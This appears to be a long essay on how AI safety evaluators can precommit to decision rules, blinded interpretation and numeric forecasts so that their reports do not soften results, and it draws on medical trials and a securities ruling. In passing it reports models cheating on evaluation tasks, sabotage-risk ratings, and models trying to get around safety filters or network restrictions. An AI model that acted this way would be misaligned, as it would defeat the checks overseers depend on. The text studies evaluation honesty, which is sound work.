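The caveats that evaluators often add to protect readers may have little effect. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, 150 clinicians read abstracts with a limitations section and 150 read abstracts without one. Their confidence in the results was almost the same, at 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it. The fictional evaluator would probably help a hurried reader more by putting the 31 out of 50 and the 50% threshold in the summary than by adding a paragraph of caveats.

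## Agreeing what results will mean before seeing them

The fictional evaluator's test plan set a 50% threshold but didn't state how sure the evaluator had to be that the model was above it. The evaluator could therefore defend writing "no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability" about a score of 31 out of 50. A complete decision rule, which states in writing which conclusion follows from each result, would have settled what to conclude from that score.

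### Three rules for the same score

A result of 31 out of 50 has a 95% interval of 48% to 74%. An evaluator could compare this result with the 50% threshold in at least three ways.

| Rule | Solved tasks needed to count as dangerous | Conclusion from 31 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone decides | 26 or more | The model crosses the threshold |
| The bottom of the interval must be above 50% | 32 or more | The evaluator hasn't shown that the model crosses the threshold |
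| The model counts as dangerous unless the top of the interval is below 50% | 19 or more | The evaluator can't rule out that the model crosses the threshold |

The cut-offs come from the Wilson formula. With 50 tasks, the whole interval lies on one side of 50% when the score differs from 50% by more than

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.139

or 13.9 percentage points. A model that solves 32 tasks (64%) is just far enough above the threshold, and a model that solves 18 (36%) is just far enough below it. With one more solved task, the fictional model would have counted as dangerous under all three rules.

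The evaluator had planned to base its conclusion on the score itself. After seeing the score, it wrote "no conclusive evidence", which in effect changed the requirement so that the bottom of the interval had to be above 50%.

None of these rules is right for every test, because a rule that misses fewer dangerous models also raises more false alarms. Under the plan, a model with a true success rate of 62% is dangerous and one with a true rate of 40% isn't.

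| Rule | Chance of missing the 62% model | Chance of flagging the 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone decides | 6% | 6% |
| The bottom of the interval must be above 50% | 55% | Under 0.1% |
| Dangerous unless the top of the interval is below 50% | Under 0.1% | 66% |

Someone who thinks missing a danger is far worse than delaying a product will accept the 66% false alarms, but a developer with a launch date probably won't. They can argue about this honestly before the test, but once they know the score is 31, each also knows which rule gives the answer they want. They should therefore agree on the rule in advance.

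The choice of rule matters less with a longer test. If the suite had 200 tasks and the model solved 62% of them, it would count as dangerous under every rule. The rules would give different results only if the model solved between 87 and 113 tasks, or roughly 44% to 56%.

Medical researchers often write such rules into their plans. The Finnish FACADE trial, reported in *Ambulatory Care vs Overnight Hospitalization After Anterior Surgery for Cervical Radiculopathy* (Lönnrot, Taimela and colleagues, 2024), tested whether patients could safely go home on the day of a neck operation. The researchers presumed that going home early was worse unless the data ruled it out. To rule it out, the top of the 95% interval for the difference had to be below 17.3 points on a disability scale from 0 to 100. The same-day patients were 1.1 points worse off, with an interval from 4.6 points better to 6.8 points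 worse, so the researchers concluded that same-day discharge was no worse by their definition.

Choosing a threshold in advance can limit what researchers conclude from a result. *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement* (Paavola, Malmivaara and colleagues, 2018) reports FIMPACT, a Finnish trial that compared a common shoulder operation with a placebo operation and with exercise. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of less than 15 points on a 100-point pain scale wouldn't matter to patients. After two years, patients who had the operation reported 12 points less pain when moving the arm than those who exercised, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.008). Without the threshold, the researchers could have announced that surgery worked better than exercise, but they reported that the difference was too small to be clinically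 important.

But the researchers compared the threshold only with the average difference of 12 points. The interval ran from 3.2 to 20.9 points, so if they had been required to rule out a worthwhile benefit, they would have had to leave the question open. They also had other reasons to distrust the average. Patients knew whether they had exercised or had an operation, and the researchers had excluded some likely poor performers from the surgery group only.

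### Interpreting results without knowing which group is which

A decision rule usually covers only the main number. Researchers still have to decide what to make of side effects, secondary outcomes and odd results, and they may be kinder to the treatment they hoped would work. Järvinen, Sihvonen and colleagues (2014), in *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias*, describe a way to prevent this, in which researchers interpret the results before they know who received what:

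1. A statistician analyses the data and labels the groups A and B.
2. The researchers discuss what they would conclude if A were the treatment, and what they would conclude if B were.
3. They write down both interpretations, agree to make no more changes, and sign the document.
4. Someone who holds the code reveals which group is which.
5. The researchers publish the interpretation that matches.

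Signing the document commits researchers to their interpretation of the results. A researcher who wants to call a small advantage for group A "promising" has to accept that A may turn out to be the placebo.

The method grew out of a 1996 proposal by the Danish researcher Peter Gøtzsche that authors write two complete papers, one for each possible identity of the groups. Järvinen's co-authors tried this in 2004, found it very onerous, and never did it again. For a later trial of two kinds of surgical nail for broken shins, they wrote only the minutes of a meeting, which took slightly longer than agreeing on a single interpretation.

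In FIDELITY, a trial of knee surgery, the investigators also asked an outside researcher to check both interpretations. He did not object to the main finding, which was almost no difference between surgery and placebo surgery after a year. But he suggested that the investigators might have wanted a clear verdict of "no benefit", and had been too quick to dismiss signs of a difference at two months. The investigators looked again and realised they had ignored differences between the groups at the start of the trial. Once they adjusted for these, the difference at two months disappeared.

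The check clearly improved the analysis, but it came after the investigators had submitted the paper. They therefore made the adjustment knowing which group was which, and it supported the conclusion the reviewer suspected they preferred. Järvinen and colleagues recommend getting the outside check before submission and labeling any analysis added after unblinding as exploratory. The reviewer also already had ties to the work, since he had co-written the paper on the method and suggested using it in FIDELITY.

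In a later trial, Ito, Horikoshi and colleagues (2023, *Efficacy of the unified protocol for transdiagnostic cognitive-behavioral treatment*) brought in the outsider earlier. They assigned 104 Japanese patients with depression or anxiety to either a form of psychotherapy or a waiting list, and both groups received their usual care. The data manager revealed which group was which only after an experienced psychotherapy researcher with no role in the trial had examined the interpretation documents. But the coded labels probably concealed little, because one group's average depression score had fallen to about 12 while the other's was still about 17, and anyone who expected therapy to help could guess which group had received it.

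Two members of FIDELITY's writing committee had already had access to the data when the trial reached its five-year follow-up. Both withdrew from interpreting it (Sihvonen, Paavola and colleagues, 2020, *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy for a degenerative meniscus tear*).

In FACADE, before patients had finished their follow-up, the committee discussed how it might interpret the data, agreed on what it called predefined interpretative commitments, and planned the blinded meeting. An independent statistician then ran the analysis and chaired that meeting, where the committee chose an interpretation in writing. The committee signed the minutes only after breaking the code, whereas the FIMPACT committee signed first, which gives readers better proof of the order of events.

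FIMPACT had three groups, labelled A, B and C, so the labels could match the treatments in six ways. The committee agreed in writing on all the alternative interpretations. Even so, the published abstract concludes that the operation "provided no benefit" over placebo surgery, which is stronger than the data allow. For pain when moving the arm, the interval ran from 0.2 points in favour of the placebo to 18.1 points in favour of the operation, which is more than the 15 points that the researchers considered worthwhile. Blinding wouldn't prevent this kind of overstatement, because a committee that tends to read "not significant" as "no benefit" will do so whichever treatment each label stands for.

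### Whether blinding the interpreter reduces bias

The title of Järvinen and colleagues' paper says that blinded interpretation can "effectively diminish" bias. In the abstract, they write only that it "may" make misleading interpretations less frequent. The abstract's wording is fairer, because they describe two trials that used the method but don't compare them with anything. Later trials don't test the method either, and there seems to be no controlled evidence that people who interpret blinded results write fairer conclusions.

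Evidence on a related question is mildly encouraging. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, found that trials exaggerated a treatment's benefit when the outcome required judgement and the people measuring it knew who had received the treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes of this kind, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), where 1 would mean no exaggeration. The ratio was 1.01 when the reviewers pooled studies that mixed judged and objective outcomes. Deciding what a result means also requires judgement, so knowing who received the treatment could distort it in the same way. But measuring a patient differs from writing a conclusion, and Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the wider evidence on unblinded trials as inconsistent.

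Researchers could test this directly at little cost, since they would not need to recruit new patients. They could give the same results to several hundred analysts, tell a random half which group is which, and have independent raters compare the conclusions with the data. The spin trials in medicine already randomised readers in a similar way.

Some psychology journals also decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. In this format, called a registered report, the journal judges the importance of the question and the quality of the method, as *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* explains. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers and found that the registered reports supported their first hypothesis far less often.

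That difference could have several causes. Journals can't reject a registered report because its result is disappointing, and researchers can't try ten analyses and publish the best. Researchers may also choose the format for riskier hypotheses, or to repeat studies they doubt. Interpretation might explain part of the gap, since an author who is guaranteed publication has less need to present a failed prediction as a partial success. But the comparison can't separate that from the other causes, and it measured how often hypotheses succeeded, not how often conclusions went beyond the data. It is therefore good evidence that committing early is associated with fewer reported successes, but only weak evidence about softened conclusions.

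An AI evaluator could copy the guarantee of publication. If the developer agreed before testing that the report would be published whatever the score, it would give up the option of withdrawing quietly, which METR's pilot allowed.

### Sentences written before the test

Before running any task in the cyber suite, the evaluator could write a one-sentence conclusion for each possible score and file these conclusions with the registered test plan.

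| Tasks solved | Sentence agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | "The model solved N of 50 cyber tasks, and its true rate is probably below our danger threshold of 50%." |
| 19 to 25 | "The model solved N of 50 cyber tasks, which does not exceed our danger threshold of 50%, but we cannot rule out a true rate above it." |
| 26 to 31 | "The model solved N of 50 cyber tasks, above our danger threshold of 50%, but we cannot rule out a true rate at or below it." |
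| 32 to 50 | "The model solved N of 50 cyber tasks, and its true rate is probably above our danger threshold of 50%." |
| Suite not completed | "We did not complete the cyber tests, so we cannot say whether the model is above our danger threshold." |

If the model solved 31 tasks, the evaluator would have to publish the sentence agreed for 26 to 31. The evaluator should also commit to using that sentence in the summary, because otherwise the summary could be milder than the agreed wording in the body of the report. It should specify the practical consequences too, for instance that the developer must treat any model with 26 or more solved tasks as dangerous until a longer test shows otherwise.

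Each possible score needs exactly one sentence of interpretation, agreed before anyone sees the results. Aina's work on persuasion suggests that an evaluator who prepares three interpretations of a high score can still choose among them later.

Some AI researchers already decide how they will word their findings before they see the results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper tests models well behind the best available at the time. Its preregistration included "framing maps", which link possible results to the wording of its own abstract, and the paper lists its deviations from the plan. Two of its three confirmatory hypotheses succeeded and one failed. The introduction reports all three outcomes, but the abstract mentions only one of the successes. An evaluator who commits to wording should therefore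 also commit to which results the summary will include.

Blinding needs more adaptation. Suppose the evaluator tests the new model alongside the developer's previous one, which solved 29 of the 50 tasks. A colleague labels the models A and B, and the person who writes the conclusions sees only that A solved 31 tasks and B solved 29. She can't dismiss 31 as "similar to the previous model" because she doesn't know which model came first. She has to judge both scores against the threshold, and any excuse she finds for one will probably apply to the other.

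She may guess, because new models usually score higher than old ones and anyone who reads the logs may recognise a model's style. The colleague could make guessing harder by adding invented score sheets, perhaps with 22, 27 and 36 solved tasks, and asking for a conclusion on each. Only the colleague would know which sheets were real. Staff who ran the tests or dealt with the developer would not take part, like the two committee members in FIDELITY. This adaptation is untested, and it would suit the scores better than the overall judgement of risk, which depends on knowing the model and its safeguards.

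Plans will change, so the evaluator also needs a public log of deviations. A useful entry gives the date, the old and new rules, the conclusion under each, the reason for the change, who asked for it, and whether that person had seen any scores. If the plan didn't cover the three tasks for which the model looked up a published answer, the log would show the score with those tasks counted as solved, counted as failed, and left out. All three scores are above 50% and their intervals include 50%, so the agreed sentence stays the same apart from the numbers.

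### What the STREAM standard asks for

A reporting standard for developers already includes part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. To meet the minimum for its "falsification" item, a report has to state which test results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it also has to state whether the developer preregistered these interpretations, either publicly or with a credible third party.

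The standard comes with sample text. In it, an invented developer tells the British and American government institutes, before testing, that it will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five conditions hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help.
- Testers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
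- Four or more internal threat scenarios show a major increase in danger.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards.

A reader could check a finished report against this list in minutes. But the criterion for full credit is weak if read literally, because a report only has to state *whether* the developer preregistered its interpretations. Answering "we did not" would seem to be enough. The standard also covers only how well developers report their tests, so a developer could satisfy it with absurdly lenient conditions.

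Few developers did even this much in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three even partially met the falsification item, which was one of seven items that no report met.

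Three reports are a tiny sample, and all of them came out before the standard did, so the companies weren't ignoring it. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied. But they sent their assessments to the companies for comment and chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally and that Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. However, an explanation of how the separate results would combine into a higher or lower level of risk was missing.

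### Results that nobody foresaw

A rule set in advance can cover only the results its author anticipated. METR's plan for GPT-5.6 Sol had a standard way to score cheating, but the model cheated so often that METR no longer trusted the resulting time horizon estimate. An evaluator that had committed to publishing a specific sentence for each possible time horizon would have had to publish a misleading one.

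The evaluator could avoid this by including a default for surprises in its plan. For example, if something unforeseen affects more than a tenth of the tasks, the evaluator would report the score under every reasonable method and base its conclusion on the most worrying score, unless it can explain publicly why the method behind it is wrong. METR did the first part voluntarily when it published all three estimates. Someone still has to decide which methods are reasonable, but the evaluator would have to make that judgement publicly and show the original rule next to the new one.

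McCaslin and colleagues similarly allow evaluators to revise a preregistered interpretation when new factors emerge, provided the report acknowledges the change. This seems right, because an evaluator who could never depart from a bad rule would soon stop registering rules.

### Lenient rules, and who writes them

An evaluator that wants a mild conclusion could start with a lenient rule. FACADE's margin of 17.3 points shows how lenient a rule can be. Patients who stayed overnight had an average disability score of 12.2 after six months. With an interval of the same width, patients who went home early could have averaged over 23, almost twice as much disability, and still have counted as no worse off. But the researchers took the margin from an earlier estimate of the smallest difference that matters to patients, and they would have reached the same conclusion with a margin of seven points.

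Anyone can do this arithmetic because the researchers published their margin. Fixing a rule early doesn't make it strict, but it lets critics challenge the rule before there is a score to defend, and the evaluator has to argue for the threshold without knowing whom it will help. The plan could make that argument easier to judge by listing how earlier models would have done under the rule. If no existing model comes near the threshold, including those already used in serious attacks, the threshold is probably too high.

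Developers often help write these rules, which is reasonable because they know their models and safeguards best and many of the thresholds come from their own policies. But a developer has usually tested its model before an outside evaluator arrives, so it may already have a good idea of the results when the rules are agreed. If it has seen the model solve 60% of similar tasks, it has an obvious reason to suggest a threshold of 70%.

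The evaluator can set the rule before it discusses the model with the developer, or reuse the rule from its previous report. If the developer proposes a change, the register should contain both versions, the reasons, and the developer's statement of any related scores it has already seen. An outside panel could also set the threshold. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, eight independent biosecurity experts agree on a threshold over three rounds of discussion, and OpenAI surveyed 20 experts for its biology threshold. Panels don't face a launch deadline, but they have their own biases, especially if the developer picks the members.

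### Short deadlines and overall risk

Evaluators may have only days with a new model, and wording their conclusions takes time away from testing. McCaslin and colleagues report that before some past releases, safety teams had only hours or days to consider the results, and in their standard they ask developers to state how long the teams had. Such deadlines are a reason to write the rule earlier. The table of sentences for the cyber suite doesn't depend on the model, so the evaluator can prepare it months ahead and reuse it for the next model. If the scores arrive the night before a launch, the evaluator then has a default conclusion and doesn't have to negotiate one at the last minute. Blinding is harder to fit in because it requires a colleague to prepare the labels and a meeting after the analysis.

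The hardest problem is that rules set in advance work better for single tests than for overall risk. Suppose an evaluator calls a model dangerous if it crosses the threshold on any of the eight suites, each with 50 tasks. A model with a true rate of 40% on every suite has about a 6% chance of crossing each threshold by luck. If the suites are independent, it has about a 38% chance of crossing at least one. Requiring three crossings avoids most of these false alarms, but it also clears a model that is excellent at hacking and poor at everything else.

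A second stage of testing would help. If the model crosses the threshold on any subject, the evaluator could run 200 new tasks on that subject and base its conclusion on the second score. A model with a true rate of 40% would solve more than half of them only about 0.2% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 62% would almost always do so. The evaluator would have to write those tasks in advance and keep them secret, which is expensive, and the developer would have to allow the extra time.

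A count of solved tasks can't show whether the safeguards will hold, or whether real attackers will use the model in ways the tests don't resemble. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to judge risk as a whole instead of applying fixed thresholds. They suggest that a developer publish a set of results that would indicate substantially higher risk than expected, without promising to follow it mechanically. An evaluator could do the same and explain any departure in its log. This constrains the evaluator less than a binding rule does, and it works only if the evaluator states its overall judgement precisely enough, for example as a probability, for readers to tell whether the results changed it.

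## Turning hedged wording into claims that can be checked

Evaluators and developers usually state their overall judgements in words. Suppose the fictional evaluator ends its report with "Serious misuse of the model is unlikely." No event can contradict this sentence, because it gives no probability or time period. If nothing happens, it looks right, and if criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network a month later, the evaluator can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen.

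"Low risk" is even vaguer, because it can mean a small chance of harm or a small amount of harm on average. For catastrophes, these are very different. A 1% chance of a million deaths is a low probability, but it amounts to 10,000 deaths on average.

"No strong evidence of danger" describes the evaluator's findings, so nothing the model does later can prove it wrong. It also mixes up the likelihood of danger with the evaluator's confidence in that estimate, so a reader can't tell whether the evaluator thinks the model is probably safe or hardly looked. US intelligence analysts try to keep likelihood and confidence apart. In an invented example from National Intelligence University (2024), an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that she has moderate confidence in this, but not that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that she has low confidence.

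### How differently people read the same words

People who agree on a sentence can mean different things by it. In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate at the CIA, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what chance they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

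One remedy is to give each hedging word a fixed probability range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, did this for its 2007 report, and DeSmog, a climate news site, lists the main terms. *ICD 203* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out a similar scale for American intelligence agencies.

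| Term | IPCC, 2007 | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55% to 80% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20% to 45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% to 20% |

An intelligence analyst can call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist can only call it "unlikely". An evaluator that uses these words has to state which scale it is following or publish its own.

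Both scales are also too coarse for catastrophes. The lowest band in ICD 203, "remote," covers 1% to 5%. A developer estimating the chance of a global disaster would need separate terms for one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. Budescu and colleagues (2009) tested how the public read the probability terms in the IPCC's 2007 report, and later repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%, but the public's average estimate was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Grist reported that readers took "very likely" to mean 55% to 90%, when the scientists meant at least 90%.

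If people read evaluator reports in the same way, vague wording won't always help the developer. An evaluator who writes "very unlikely" and means 5% could alarm readers who take it to mean 40%. But the people studied were members of the public reading about the climate, and a regulator who reads evaluator reports for a living may interpret such wording more accurately.

Putting numbers next to the words helps somewhat. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that, in the international study, 27% of participants who saw only the IPCC's phrases understood the intended meaning, compared with 40% of those who also saw the probability in brackets.

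Authors may also ignore an official scale. ODNI states that analysts must use the terms in the ICD 203 scale, but a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments estimates in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it. That estimate is one person's recollection.

### "Very low" and "low" in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic uses hedged wording for one of the most serious risks it assesses, which is that its models will act against its wishes in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

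The following July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again rated the risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview that April in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). By this rating, the risk had risen but was still "very low", and readers can't tell from the wording whether it had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

Anthropic does not attach a probability, range or period to "very low" in either the summary of the Opus 5 card or the section that updates the rating. It is much more exact about individual tests in the same card. For example, it treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and reports that Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872.

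In August 2026, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported this near the top. In its next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after it learned more about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That could mean that Anthropic now thought a catastrophe was more likely, or that its estimate had barely changed but it was less confident in it. If Anthropic had given a probability with a range, readers could have told which it meant.

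The 22 September summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low", again without a number, and refers readers to the August report for the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section of definitions and a long argument made up of separate claims. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four narrower claims support it, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify a lower probability than any one could alone if they are independent, but not if they draw on the same evidence. To check this step, a reader needs to know what numbers the words stand for and how much the evidence for the four claims overlaps.

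Anthropic has also mixed up the two ratings. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. If the two passages had given percentages, such as 5% and 1%, readers could have seen how large the mistake was. Less than two months later, Anthropic deliberately changed the rating from "very low" to "low".

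Outside review doesn't necessarily make the wording clearer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument behind the August rating on METR's behalf. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change any of their conclusions. Any reviewer who endorses or disputes the word "low" may have a different probability in mind from the developer, and nobody will notice the difference unless both write down a number.

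### Rewriting a hedge as a forecast

An evaluator turns a hedge into a forecast by naming an event, giving its probability and a date, and saying who will decide whether it happened.

For "We found no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability", the obvious event is a longer test. Suppose a second evaluator has 200 new cyber tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If every true success rate seemed equally likely before the first test, the score of 31 out of 50 implies about a 93% chance that the model will solve more than half of the new tasks. (The calculation weights each possible success rate by how well it fits the first score, then averages the chance of passing 100 tasks over all of them.) The evaluator could therefore write:

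"We estimate a 93% chance that this model will solve more than 100 of 200 new cyber tasks with its safeguards switched off. A second evaluator will run the tasks by 30 June 2027."

A reader would probably not guess that this and "no conclusive evidence" describe the same score. If the evaluator has a good reason to choose a lower number, such as a suspicion that the first 50 tasks were unusually easy, it could write 80% and explain the difference.

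Other hedged phrases have to be tied to different events. Only the first probability in this table follows from the test result, and the evaluator would have to estimate the rest using its own judgement.

| Hedge | Forecast | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "No conclusive evidence of dangerous capability" | 93% that the model solves more than 100 of 200 new cyber tasks | A second evaluator runs the tasks by 30 June 2027 |
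| "The safeguards appear robust" | 25% that outside testers get a working attack past them | A paid contest for 20 testers, ending on 31 March 2027 |
| "Serious misuse is unlikely" | 10% that criminals use the model in an attack that costs a victim over $10 million | Three named security experts vote on 31 December 2027 |

An evaluator can still be evasive with numbers if it builds up a record of easy successes by forecasting only events that nobody expects, such as a 1% chance that the model will shut down a national power grid within a month. To prevent this, it should register its questions and decision rules before testing, then fill in the probabilities when it has the results.

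The evaluator also has to say what happens if nobody runs the second test. A developer that expects an embarrassing result could refuse access, and the forecast would never resolve. A public list of open and abandoned forecasts, with the reason for each abandonment, would at least show how often this happens.

### The Brier score

Once the outcomes are known, anyone can score the forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened:

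B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the evaluator stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The formula rewards evaluators who write what they believe. Suppose an evaluator believes that an event has probability q but writes p. The score it should expect is

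q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The evaluator can't change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for misstating its belief, and it disappears only if p equals q. An evaluator who believes 40% and writes 40% expects a score of 0.24. If it writes 20% to please the developer, it expects

0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.28

However, that is an average over many forecasts. On any single one, the softened number will probably look better, because the event has a 60% chance of not happening. If it doesn't happen, the evaluator scores 0.04 for having written 20%, compared with 0.16 for an honest 40%. An evaluator who publishes one forecast and cares only about how it looks afterwards might well write 20%.

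Readers therefore need a long record before they can detect a lean. Suppose an evaluator gives a series of events a 20% chance each, and a reader suspects that 40% would have been right. The reader wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an accurate evaluator and an 80% chance of catching one that leans this far. The standard formula for the number of forecasts is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.4 − 0.2)]² ≈ 29

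With 29 forecasts, the reader would suspect a lean if at least ten of the events happened. An accurate evaluator would reach that number by chance about 5% of the time, and one who leans would go undetected about 20% of the time. Smaller leans take many more forecasts to detect, about 136 to tell 30% from 40% by the same standard.

The forecasts also have to be independent. Eight forecasts about the same model could all fail for one reason, such as a new method of bypassing its safeguards, so a reader may learn little more from them than from one forecast. An evaluator with five independent forecasts resolving each year would need almost six years to reach 29, and its staff and methods would probably have changed by then.

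Even a clear pattern shows only that the evaluator's probabilities were too low, and the evaluator may have believed all of them. An evaluator that states a milder view than it holds should expect a worse Brier score, but readers can't use the score to tell a dishonest evaluator from an overoptimistic one.

### Rare disasters, changing safeguards and false precision

A track record is least useful for the catastrophes that matter most. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. A year without a catastrophe is only about 1.04 times as probable under the first estimate as under the second, so the record would favour the first evaluator by 20 to 1 only after about 73 such years. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's ratings in *Claude Opus 4.8*, arguing that the absence of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets the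 risk from more capable models.

The Brier score also barely penalizes understating a small risk. If an evaluator believes the risk is 5% but reports 1%, its expected score rises by only 0.0016.

Evaluators can instead forecast smaller, more frequent events related to the larger risk. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic or an outside evaluator could forecast that rate for the next model, and the forecast could be checked within months. But it would be only as informative as the monitoring, and a low rate of small violations doesn't rule out a rare and serious one.

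Safeguards can make a useful forecast look wrong. If an evaluator forecasts a 60% chance of serious misuse and the developer responds by blocking the dangerous requests, the misuse may never happen, and the evaluator gets a poor score even though the warning worked. The evaluator can avoid this by making the forecast conditional, for example "60% if the developer releases the model with its present safeguards", and cancelling it if the safeguards change. But developers are most likely to act on the most alarming forecasts, so those will tend to be cancelled, and the remaining record will mostly cover cases that caused little concern. Tests with the safeguards switched off are easier to score because the developer's response doesn't affect them.

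Precise numbers can also mislead. The 93% above depends on the new tasks being as hard as the old ones, and it doesn't measure the risk of real attacks. A reader who sees it in a headline may take it for the chance of a disaster. For overall risk, an evaluator may have little more than a guess, and writing "3%" instead of "low" makes that guess look like a measurement. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief thinks nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and would prefer a few broad ranges.

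Ranges are ambiguous too. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* points out that "between 10% and 90%" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some experts say 10% and the others say 90%. An evaluator whose staff disagree can publish each person's estimate anonymously. The evaluator should also state the basis for each number, so that readers know whether it is a test result (93% on 50 tasks) or a judgment (3% after an hour's discussion).

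### What a court can check in an opinion

Some judgements in an evaluator report will never be proven right or wrong, but readers can still ask whether the evaluator held the opinion and had the basis for it that the wording implies. The US Supreme Court considered these questions for company statements in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public in 2005, it told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares argued that Omnicare's statement had been false or misleading.

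The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it identified three ways an opinion can still make a company liable, and each has a counterpart in the cyber report.

An evaluator may state an opinion it doesn't hold. If it writes "we believe serious misuse is unlikely" but its lead tester has privately put the chance at 70%, it has misstated what she believes.

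An opinion can also contain a factual claim. The Court's example was a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology that competitors can't get. If competitors have it too, her statement is untrue even if she is sincere. Similarly, if a report says "we consider the danger low because the model failed most of the cyber tasks", anyone can check whether the model failed most of them against the 31 solved tasks.

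The third fault is leaving out facts about how the speaker reached the opinion. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume the company has asked a lawyer. If it hasn't, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement can mislead even if the company believes it. Likewise, the reader of an evaluator report will assume that "we believe the safeguards are adequate" follows some attempt to break them. If the evaluator only read the developer's description of the safeguards, it should say so.

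The Court didn't require companies to mention every contrary fact. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, leaving out the doubts might not mislead anyone. Similarly, an evaluator could omit one tester's objection after considering it properly, but it would be hard to defend omitting that half the team disagreed. The Court also warned that investors would find it hard to bring a claim over omissions because they must identify specific missing facts. It sent the pension funds' claim back to the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had omitted such facts.

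The case was decided under a securities statute that lets buyers of shares sue over false or misleading statements in the documents companies file when they sell those shares. Applying the ruling to evaluator reports is only an analogy, and the ruling doesn't give the public a right to sue an evaluator over a mild conclusion. An evaluator that sincerely believed its conclusion and had done the work the conclusion implied would also pass all three checks, even if the conclusion was far milder than its results support. The checks would be more useful against an evaluator that didn't believe its own conclusion, but only if a reader could get a dated record of what it did believe.

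## Comparing the conclusion before and after the developer saw it

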